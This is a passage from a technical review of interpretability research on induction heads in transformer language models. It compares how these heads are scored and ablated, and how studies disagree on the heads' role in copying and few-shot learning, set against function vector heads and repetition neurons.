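3. The induction head copies the identity of "Petrov" to the final position, which raises that token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

In symbols, let $e(t)$ be the vector for token $t$, and let $M$ be the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. After the early layer, the residual stream at position $j$ is roughly $e(t_j) + M e(t_{j-1})$. The induction head's match score between positions $i$ and $j$ then contains the term

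$$\bigl(W_Q\, e(t_i)\bigr) \cdot \bigl(W_K M\, e(t_{j-1})\bigr),$$

which is large when $t_{j-1} = t_i$. The token at $j$ itself has little effect on where the head attends, but it determines what the head copies. Because the rule doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, it also works for names that never appeared in training.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the key at "Petrov" would contain nothing about "Anna". GPT-2 seems to have a second method, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first "Anna" to the second, and the induction head attends to the token after that position.

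Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, described his group's test of this account in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The group used two-layer models with attention but no feed-forward layers. They replaced a head's attention weights with idealized ones and measured how much this reduced the damage from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, a rule that matched one earlier token avoided about 65%, and matching pairs of tokens as well raised this to about 75%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore came from something other than these exact matches.

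### Scoring heads on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, because tracing the weights is too hard in large models. The head must show two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Copying means its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens are useful because in ordinary text a head could attend to the right word just by favouring plausible next words.

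For prefix matching, they repeat 25 random tokens four times and average the share of attention that goes to the token induction would predict. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use a similar test with 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ followed by a second copy $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$. If $a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$ is the attention weight from a token in the second copy to the successor of its twin in the first, the score is

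$$S_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1}).$$

A head that always attends to the right place scores 1.

To score copying, Olsson and colleagues convert a head's output directly into its effect on every token's logit, leaving out any later layers. They subtract the average effect and keep only the increases. They then calculate the share of the total increase, over all tokens in the sample, that goes to the token the head attends to, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. Their larger models contain a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores, which are not induction heads.

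### Loss at token 50 and token 500

The two scores identify the heads but don't measure how much the model gains from them. For this, Olsson and colleagues compared the model's loss at two places in a text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so lower is better. They averaged over 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each and took the difference, here written so that a higher number means more benefit from context:

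$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

They call this the in-context learning score and subtract in the opposite order. Yin and Steinhardt renamed it the token-loss difference, because many people use "in-context learning" for a different ability, learning a task from solved examples. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and type, so $D$ mostly reflects what the model gains from later details, such as names that recur.

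The study covered 34 models, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. In the larger ones, $D$ was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 within a short window, and then stayed there. A $D$ of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (as a geometric average). Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models didn't form induction heads, and their $D$ stayed small.

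That timing could be a coincidence, or both changes could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They let each head blend the previous token's key into the current one, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models with this change developed the ability, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The induction mechanism can therefore produce the rise in $D$ on its own, at least in very small models. Ablation can test more directly whether a finished model depends on its induction heads.

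### Ablation with frozen attention patterns

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations by repeating the test on the same heads at many stages of training. Their main series of small models consists of six with attention only and six that also have feed-forward layers. The models have one to six layers and 12 heads per layer, for a total of 504 heads.

Each ablation took two runs. The first ran the intact model on a text and saved every head's attention weights. The second replaced one head's output with zeros and forced all the other heads to use the saved weights. Later heads therefore attended to the same positions as before, and the ablation changed only the information they received from those positions.

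Ablating a head while keeping the attention weights fixed isolates what the head contributes through the content of its output. In a model without feed-forward layers, fixing these weights makes the calculation almost entirely linear. The logits are then a sum of terms, apart from a rescaling step at the end, and ablating a head subtracts the terms that involve it. Researchers can therefore compare the contributions of different heads and roughly add them up, which ordinary ablation doesn't allow.

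However, freezing hides any effect a head has on where later heads attend. In the "Anna Petrov" example, the previous-token head's only role is to affect where the induction head attends. If the previous-token head is zeroed while the attention weights are frozen, the induction head still attends to "Petrov". The previous-token head would therefore seem to contribute little to copying, even though deleting it without freezing would break the mechanism. Freezing also prevents later heads from compensating for the loss by attending elsewhere. As a result, the main results don't show what would happen if someone pruned the head and ran the model normally. For comparison, the paper also describes full ablation, where everything after the head can change.

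### Strong evidence without feed-forward layers, weaker evidence with them

In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference from when they began forming until the end of training. The researchers ablated every head in turn, so all the non-induction heads served as controls, which is better than using a random sample. Replacing outputs with zeros is also less of a problem than usual, because induction heads in these models form in the last layer and no later layers receive the unusual input.

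The small models with feed-forward layers gave similar results, but Olsson and colleagues call them only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Zeroing a head can disrupt a later feed-forward layer, which overstates the head's role, while a second head with the same information can hide that role. The results were also less regular. In the four-layer model, no heads stood out as clearly as in the other models, and in the six-layer model, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect from removing the others.

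They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, which range from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The compute required grows faster than model size, because a larger model has more heads and each test run also takes more compute. The largest model has 1,600 heads, and ablating each one would require another pass over 10,000 texts at every saved stage of training. Their evidence for large models is the timing, examples of what individual heads do, and the similarity between the training curves of small and large models.

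### When removing a head raises the score

Ablating most of the other heads in the attention-only models increased the token-loss difference, making in-context learning appear to improve. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can often predict the same token in two ways. Suppose one head helps the model complete "San" with "Francisco" from what it learned in training. Without that head, the model does badly the first time the name comes up, but if the text has already mentioned San Francisco, an induction head can supply the missing word. An induction head has more earlier text to copy from at token 500 than at token 50, so the loss rises less at token 500 and the difference grows.

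Some invented losses show how the score can mislead:

| Model (invented numbers) | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Induction head removed | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "San Francisco" head removed | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Equal damage at every position | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The third model scores higher than the intact one but predicts worse at both positions. The last model predicts worst at token 500, yet its score is normal. Subtracting the loss at token 50 is a crude control because damage that is equal everywhere cancels out, so a normal score can't show that an ablation was harmless. Anyone who reports the difference should also report the two losses.

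Comparing intact models reveals the same weakness. After the early window, $D$ was about the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction cancelled it out.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) instead plotted the damage at every token position. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, they ablated 9% of the heads in three models of up to 3 billion parameters, replacing the heads' outputs with averages. Removing induction heads did more and more damage as the text went on. They also removed function vector heads, whose output compactly represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. This damage appeared early in the text and then mostly levelled off, so comparing tokens 50 and 500 would miss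 much of it. In the conventionally trained model, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for late tokens.

### Eight small open models in 2026

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, repeated the basic removal test on eight small, publicly downloadable models, all with feed-forward layers. In each, he zeroed the head with the highest prefix-matching score and measured the change in a score for completing copied sequences. He compared this change with the effects of zeroing 24 random heads, one at a time, and of removing the whole feed-forward layer in the same block. In the table, a positive loss means that copying got worse, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the top head's effect and the average for random heads.

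| Model | Top prefix-matching score | Copying loss, head removed | Copying loss, feed-forward layer removed | $z$ against random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.946 | 0.097 | 0.258 | −0.09 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.935 | −0.056 | 0.123 | −1.50 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.08 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.466 | 0.144 | 9.57 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.039 | 0.096 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.413 | 2.158 | 0.89 |
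| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.652 | 0.650 | 4.25 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.094 | −0.270 | 2.07 |

Removing the feed-forward layer did more damage than removing the top head in five of the eight models. Saldaña Ulloa therefore concludes only that induction heads play a causal part in copying, not that attention matters more than feed-forward layers. In those five models, however, removing the top head did no statistically significant extra damage compared with removing random heads. In the other three, it did significantly more damage than removing random heads, and also more than removing the layer.

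The comparison is also uneven, as it was in OPT-66B, because a feed-forward layer in these models has roughly as many parameters as 16 to 32 heads. Without tests of feed-forward layers elsewhere in the model, the result can't show that the layer next to the induction head has any special role in copying.

Pythia-70M had the second-largest drop in the table, 1.413, but random heads did enough damage, or varied enough, that the drop was unremarkable.

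Even the significant effects were mostly small. The intact models' copying scores were between 11.4 and 17.7 on the same scale, so removing the top head reduced the score by about 9% in Pythia-160M, 4% in OPT-125M and less than 1% in Pythia-410M. Most models have several induction heads, and the remaining ones may be enough to sustain copying. That would also explain why removing the top head in GPT-2 small made no difference, even though that head had a nearly perfect prefix-matching score.

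Yin and Steinhardt removed larger sets, from 1% to 20% of a model's heads, and measured the token-loss difference directly. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it no more than removing random heads. In models with more than 345 million, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function vector heads. The result for the smaller models doesn't fit well with the strong results from the tiny attention-only models, but the methods differ a great deal. Yin and Steinhardt let attention change after the ablation, replaced the removed heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros, and left out induction heads that also ranked high as function vector heads.

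The effect of removing induction heads may also depend on how the model was trained. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, some only on natural text and others also on short sequences of random tokens followed by a copy. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt in-context learning more than removing matched random heads. The relative loss was largest in the models trained only on natural text, although the copying data had made induction heads more active in the others. Sabry and Belz conclude that the copying data spread induction over more heads, so the model depended less on the strongest ones.

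### Whether other abilities survived

These experiments provide much more evidence about the damage to in-context learning than about which abilities remained intact. Besides measuring the token-loss difference, Olsson and colleagues made one broader comparison. They took 10,000 tokens from different texts and recorded how the loss on each changed during the window in which induction heads formed. They then checked whether ablating a head changed those losses in the opposite direction. Ablating induction heads did, so removing them partly undid what the model had learned in that window.

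The changes in that window fit the mechanism. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model became better at finishing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before. Removing induction heads should therefore improve a few predictions where repetition is misleading. But the comparison measures change in only one direction, so it would not show whether an ablation also harmed grammar or factual knowledge in ways unrelated to this window.

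Saldaña Ulloa tested a separate ability in Pythia-160M by measuring how much worse the model predicts impossible letter strings than real words. After he removed the top induction head, this gap was 100.9% of its original size, and removing a random head also left it almost unchanged. Taken alone, this looks like selective removal that damaged copying but left knowledge of spelling intact.

The control is weak, however, because the gap mostly reflects how the tokenizer works. It splits impossible strings into more pieces than real words, which raises their bits per byte regardless of what the model has learned. The gap in Pythia-160M was 5.88 bits per byte before training and 4.38 at the end. Since an untrained network scores higher on this measure than a trained one, it can't be used to learn much about lost knowledge. Saldaña Ulloa also computed a version that corrects for the number of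 tokens, which grew from 1.48 to 1.85 with training. Repeating the ablation with the corrected measure would be a better test.

Larger models would need more varied controls, because their induction heads do more than repeat text. Olsson and colleagues found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that passes the random-token test, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85. The same head also attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German. Another head sorts invented examples such as "purple snake" and "June lion" by attending to earlier examples of the same type. Deleting such heads to stop a model from copying might also damage translation or classification.

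## Few-shot learning after induction heads are removed from larger models

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads only in small models, and they measured the token-loss difference, not how well a model learns a task from solved examples in the prompt. Researchers usually measure that ability by comparing accuracy with a few examples (few-shot, or ten-shot if there are ten) to accuracy with none (zero-shot). In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested models with 8 and 20 billion parameters and concluded that this ability depends on induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt later concluded that it depends mostly on a different kind of head.

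### Letter patterns with meaningless labels

Crosbie and Shutova studied two open models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They scored every head for prefix matching on repeated random tokens. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or higher, and the highest score was 0.98. They then ablated either the top 1% of heads (about ten in Llama-3-8B) or the top 3% (about thirty).

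They replaced each head's output with an average computed by running 500 long passages of ordinary English through the model. As a control, they ablated random heads in the same layers.

In the repetition task, the model sees four letters and has to answer "Foo" if they repeat in pairs, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of sequence. Whichever label the model gives the higher probability counts as its answer, so guessing scores 50%.

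With ten examples, the intact Llama-3-8B scored 91.3%. Ablating the top 1% of induction heads lowered this to 59.7%, while ablating random heads lowered it only to 85.9%. Without examples, the intact model did no better than guessing, so the ten examples raised its score by about 41 points. Ablating the induction heads removed about three quarters of that gain, and ablating random heads removed about an eighth.

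The results below are accuracies (%) on several ten-shot tasks. Recursion sequences look like V D D D, and centre-embedded sequences look like X B V B X. In the word-pair task, the model has to distinguish a fruit followed by an animal from a piece of furniture followed by a profession.

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads off | 1% random heads off | 3% induction heads off | 3% random heads off |
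|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

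With five examples in the word-pair task, removing induction heads (1% of all heads) lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 83.1% to 72.1%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 82.1%. With ten examples, the same ablation seems to do little harm, but only because the task is then very easy for the intact model.

Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros gave nearly the same result on the repetition task, 59.5%, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of average. Zeroing random heads lowered the score by only one point. However, that control was less strict because the random heads could come from any layer except the last.

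### Ordinary language tasks

The same ablations had smaller and less consistent effects on ordinary language tasks. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy (%) with no examples and with ten, before and after 1% of its heads were removed.

| Task | Intact, 0 → 10 examples | Induction heads off, 0 → 10 | Random heads off, 0 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ: does the text express an opinion? | 52.6 → 74.7 | 52.7 → 60.7 | 53.7 → 73.2 |
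| WIC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 51.4 → 61.6 | 51.3 → 57.1 | 52.0 → 59.3 |
| RTE: does one statement follow from another? | 71.1 → 79.4 | 67.2 → 72.6 | 69.0 → 77.3 |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 92.4 → 94.6 | 92.8 → 92.5 | 92.2 → 94.6 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions on a passage | 77.8 → 79.6 | 76.7 → 78.2 | 71.9 → 77.1 |
| ETHOS: is this hate speech? | 70.0 → 80.2 | 69.2 → 79.8 | 70.0 → 77.7 |

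Crosbie and Shutova focus on the gain from examples, which is ten-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy. On SUBJ, removing the induction heads reduced the gain from 22.1 points to 8.0, while removing random heads reduced it to 19.5. Their largest relative loss is 113%, on SST-2, but the gain there started at only 2.2 points and fell to −0.3.

In five of the six tasks, removing induction heads lowered ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy, and removing random heads showed no such pattern. Crosbie and Shutova take this as evidence that the heads support learning from examples rather than the model's general functioning. But zero-shot accuracy on SUBJ and WIC is close to 50% in the intact model, so it could hardly fall further. On the other four tasks, removing induction heads lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points without examples and 2.7 points with ten. Removing random heads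 lowered it by 2.1 and 1.8 points, respectively. These differences are in the direction the paper claims, but they are small.

A second version of the tasks provides better evidence. When the labels for film reviews were "Foo" and "Bar" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", the intact model still scored 94.0% with ten examples. Removing 1% of induction heads lowered this to 70.7%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 93.0%. With the ordinary labels, removing the same induction heads lowered the score by only 2.1 points. Both versions require the model to judge the sentiment of a review, so the small drop with ordinary labels suggests that this ability mostly survived. The removal mainly damaged the model's ability to work out from the examples which sentiment "Foo" stands for.

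The effect doesn't appear on every task. In InternLM2-20B, removing induction heads lowered accuracy on film reviews with meaningless labels by just 0.7 points. On RTE with meaningless labels, it lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 61.7%, while removing random heads lowered it only to 77.7%.

### Blocking only the induction pattern

Ablating a head removes everything it does, including anything unrelated to induction. Crosbie and Shutova therefore also tried attention-pattern knockout, which leaves a head running but stops it from attending to certain positions. They set the match score between two positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the attention weight between them becomes zero.

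A knockout experiment blocked the attention pattern expected of induction heads. In the letter tasks, a label always follows a colon, so an induction head at the final colon should attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. The knockout blocked this attention, along with attention to the tokens after earlier labels and line breaks. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of induction heads lowered ten-shot accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, nearly as low as removing the heads did. Most of the damage from removal therefore seems to come from losing this one pattern.

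In InternLM2-20B, knockout did more harm than removal. Blocking the pattern in 3% of the heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 61.2%, while removing the same heads reduced it to 72.5%. Crosbie and Shutova take this to mean that the heads depend on their usual pattern. Another likely reason is that a blocked head shifts its attention to other tokens and adds information from them to the residual stream, which may mislead later layers more than an average output would.

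Knockout doesn't fully identify the mechanism either, because it hides the examples' labels from a head that could use them for something other than copying. The tests also lack a control that blocks the same attention pattern in randomly chosen heads.

Crosbie and Shutova list several limits of their study. They identified induction heads by a score and did not trace the mechanism in the weights. They don't know whether induction heads form differently in models whose query heads share keys and values, and they tested knockout only on the letter and word patterns. Above all, they point out that disabling some heads can't show whether those heads are the only mechanism behind few-shot learning.

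### Heads that carry the task itself

Copying can't explain every case of few-shot learning. After the examples "hot → cold" and "big → small", a model should complete "fast →" with "slow", which isn't in the prompt. Eric Todd and colleagues, and separately Roee Hendel and colleagues, found that models condense the task shown by such examples into a vector. Adding this function vector while the model processes a prompt without useful examples can make it perform the task. Function vector heads are the heads whose outputs make up this vector.

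Yin and Steinhardt score a head $h$ for this role in three steps:

1. They run the model on correct prompts for a task $t$, such as finding opposites, and average the head's output at the last token. Call this average $\bar{h}^{\,t}$.
2. They shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small". The shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ no longer demonstrates the task.
3. They run the shuffled prompt twice, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by $\bar{h}^{\,t}$. The score is the average increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

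$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,P\bigl(y \mid \tilde{p};\ h := \bar{h}^{\,t}\bigr) - P\bigl(y \mid \tilde{p}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

As an invented example, if the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.05 after shuffled examples and 0.12 after the replacement, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. Each prompt contains ten examples, and each task has 100 prompts.

A single head usually supplies only part of the vector. Yin and Steinhardt also summed the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and added the sum about a third of the way through the network. On shuffled prompts, this restored most of the lost accuracy in most of their models, with Pythia 2.8B as the main exception.

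### Two scores that rise together

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5–15%. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

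Induction scores and function vector scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, and the top induction heads had similarly high function vector scores. A typical function vector head therefore behaves more like an induction head than most other heads do, even if its induction score isn't in the top 2%.

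The correlation arises partly from how heads develop during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector scores begin to rise around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction.

They offer two tentative explanations. One is that some heads learn induction first, and training later turns them into more useful function vector heads. This doesn't account for function vector heads that never had a high induction score. The other is that function vector heads combine induction with some further mechanism. In that case, heads with a high function vector score and a low induction score should matter less, but removing them does a lot of harm.

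Either way, the correlation makes it hard to interpret any test that removes the top induction heads. Some of those heads may also carry function vectors, and the drop in accuracy may come from losing the vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. As they removed more heads, the damage approached that from removing function vector heads, but the two sets also overlapped more.

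Ablation with exclusion separates induction heads from function vector heads by removing one kind while keeping the top 2% of the other. In a model with 1,000 heads, that top 2% is 20 heads. To remove 50 induction heads, the experimenter goes down the induction ranking and removes the first 50 that are not among the top 20 function vector heads. To remove 50 function vector heads, the experimenter skips the top 20 induction heads in the same way. Each ablation still removes 50 heads, so the comparison with removing 50 random heads remains fair.

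### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt measured ten-shot accuracy after these removals on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to score the heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy sharply, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. The main pattern held when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with another head's output instead of averages.

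For the token-loss difference, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Together, the two results look like a double dissociation.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the token-loss difference doesn't change when removing heads raises the loss equally early and late in a text. Kapl and colleagues found roughly equal increases after removing function vector heads, so the model can be worse at predicting ordinary text even if the difference barely changes.

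The comparison of few-shot accuracy also favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt select them by their measured effect on answers to few-shot prompts and then test them on few-shot prompts. They select induction heads by where the heads attend in strings of random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing prevents the selection from fitting particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage. Still, the advantage can't explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

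Not all heads involved with function vectors help, either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads by how strongly they respond to the examples' labels, in three Pythia models and two families of rules. Some of these heads, called writers, push the model towards the right answer, while others, called cancellers, push against it. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. Yin and Steinhardt's score ranks heads by how much they raise the probability of the right answer, so it should mostly pick out writers. Removing every head that responds strongly to the labels would remove both kinds, and the benefit from losing the cancellers would hide part of the harm from losing the writers.

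### How far the two studies disagree

Both studies found that removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurts few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. They differ on why this happens, and on how much of the effect would remain if the function vector heads were left in place.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of their conflict with earlier work to the choice of metric. They measured few-shot accuracy, whereas Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference. The choice of metric can't explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy.

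A better explanation is that Crosbie and Shutova didn't exclude function vector heads, which may have been among the ten or so heads they first removed from Llama-3-8B. But exclusion affects small removals only if the top induction heads and the top function vector heads overlap. In the seven models where they don't, the top 1% or 2% of induction heads is the same set with or without exclusion. The explanation therefore depends on whether the two groups overlap in Llama-3-8B, which neither study measured.

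The tasks differ at least as much. In the letter and word tasks, the right answer is always one of two or four labels that appear in the prompt. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translating a word from English to German, the answer doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model has to pick it from its whole vocabulary. A head that retrieves a token from earlier in the text is obviously useful for the first kind of task and much less useful for the second.

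Their models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, are also newer and larger than the 12 models in the later study, and their query heads share keys and values. The most direct test would be to repeat the letter tasks on Llama-3-8B, removing induction heads but keeping its function vector heads. If accuracy still fell from 91% to about 60%, the induction heads would matter for that task independently of the function vector heads.

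### Tasks that require retrieving something from the prompt

Later experiments support the idea that the type of task matters. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how reliably models recall a list in order. Its main measure is the probability that a model, after recalling one item, next recalls the item that followed it in the list. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating 50 induction heads lowered this probability from 0.98 to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Ablating a single induction head made little difference, and the gap between induction heads and random heads became clear from about ten ablated heads onward.

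In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) made the retrieval harder. They took eight random tokens, arranged them in four different orders, and repeated each arrangement eight times in a random sequence. The same token is followed by different tokens in different arrangements, so the model has to identify the current arrangement to predict the next token, which a head can't do if it attends equally to every token that followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

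Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to do this from the prompt alone. After Saanum and colleagues zeroed all the induction heads, the two smaller models predicted at chance level, and the largest did much worse than before but still better than chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

They also found that some induction heads depend on other heads to choose the right earlier token. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell whether the current arrangement matched the previous one. They call a head a context-matching head if its classifier was more than 85% accurate. Zeroing these heads sharply reduced prediction accuracy, far more than zeroing random heads that carried little of this information.

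Saanum and colleagues tested what the context-matching heads contribute, using one pair of heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They zeroed a head in layer 13 that always attends to the previous token and observed an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still mostly attended to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost entirely lost the ability to choose those from the right arrangement. In ordinary text, the same ability helps a model decide whether "Antonio" or "Francisco" should follow "San" when the text has mentioned both cities.

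Neither of these two studies excluded function vector heads from removal, so some of the removed heads may have served both purposes. This explanation is less likely here than for few-shot tasks, because a function vector would be of little obvious use for reproducing a random list. Saanum and colleagues also caution that their mechanism may not be enough for learning abstract relations from a few examples.

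### The same heads matter more in some models

How a model gets its layers also affects how much it depends on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues compared three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was a conventional model with 36 separate layers. The second started training with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly copying a block of layers. The third had 28 layers but ran eight of them twice.

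The experiments used ablation with exclusion and 19 few-shot tasks. In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. This replicates Yin and Steinhardt's main result in newly trained models. However, removing larger shares of the induction heads lowered few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the conventional one.

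Growing the model had multiplied its induction heads. Of the 12 strongest in the grown model, 10 descended from two heads in the original four layers. These copies have similar scores and so rank near each other, which means a large removal takes out many of them together. Fewer copies are then left to back each other up, so the duplication may protect the model less than one might expect.

Sabry and Belz compared models trained with and without added copied sequences and found that the training data also matters. They tested the models on 19 simple tasks with ten examples each. Many of the tasks involve selecting or changing something in the prompt. The table gives the change in average score relative to the intact model.

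| Model size | Natural text: induction heads off | Natural text: random heads off | With copied sequences: induction heads off | With copied sequences: random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At a billion parameters, removing induction heads clearly hurt few-shot learning more than removing random heads, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads from removal, so the results are compatible if some of the removed heads were both induction heads and function vector heads.

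The removals were also less targeted than they sound. Sabry and Belz describe removing the top 2% of heads in each layer, but a layer has only 12 to 24 heads, so they must have removed at least one per layer, or 4–8% of all heads. Only three of the selected heads in the smallest natural-text model, and 12 of 30 in the largest, had any measurable copying score. The others were selected because they had the highest score in a layer without induction heads. The 17% improvement from removing random heads in the smallest model also suggests that effects of this size can be partly noise.

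### A falling score or a changed answer

Accuracy on the letter tasks combines two different kinds of error. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, rebuilt the tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and scored patterned and random sequences separately. Recall is the share of sequences of one type that the model labels correctly. After they disabled the top 3% of induction heads, ten-shot recall changed as follows:

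| Task | Patterned sequences | Random sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −76.7 points | +14.5 points |
| Recursion | −77.1 | +18.7 |
| Centre-embedding | −75.4 | +37.9 |
| Word pairs, first set | −53.1 | +3.2 |
| Word pairs, second set | −63.2 | +18.3 |

The two types are equally common, so the overall loss of accuracy on the repetition task is the average of the two changes, about 31 points. This average doesn't show the large shift towards one answer. Doan and colleagues attribute the gains on random sequences to a weaker tendency to see patterns. But a model that answered "Bar" to almost everything would produce the same pattern of gains and losses in every row, so the gains don't show that the pruned model became better at recognizing randomness.

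Some of the damage was more general. Doan and colleagues examined the model's outputs after disabling several induction heads and found broken outputs. They scored the token the model actually produced, so a broken output counted as an error. Crosbie and Shutova compared only the probabilities of the available labels, which would not have revealed this problem. Under their scoring, a model that could no longer answer properly could still score 50% or more on a two-label task.

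These tasks also depend on repetition neurons, single units in the feed-forward layers that become more active when a text starts repeating itself. When Doan and colleagues zeroed 250 of the model's 458,752 neurons, all of them repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers, recall on patterned sequences fell by 38 to 68 points. Disabling these neurons and the induction heads together lowered recall by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. Disabling random neurons and random heads together changed almost nothing.

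Doan and colleagues suggest that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. But one would expect the same joint effect if the heads and neurons contributed separately, so it doesn't show that the heads act first. Either way, the skill also depends on weights outside the heads.

The same paper tested removal as a way to stop a model from getting stuck repeating a phrase. Disabling 3% of induction heads as the repetition began reduced it sharply. But disabling random heads also helped somewhat, and disabling more induction heads made repetition increase again. Zeroing a few feed-forward units in the middle layers, called repetition neurons, worked better and was more selective. It reduced repetition while lowering recall on patterned sequences by only 1.5 to 7 points, and translation quality stayed within about one BLEU point of the intact model's.

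## Separating word-for-word copying from copying of meaning

Translating a word from the prompt resembles copying, but the answer isn't a token that an induction head can find and repeat. The word and its translation may also have different numbers of tokens. "Potatoes" takes two in some models and "pommes de terre" takes more, so copying one token at a time can't match them up. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models copy text by two routes. Token induction heads, the kind described in the previous two sections, copy the next token, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word.

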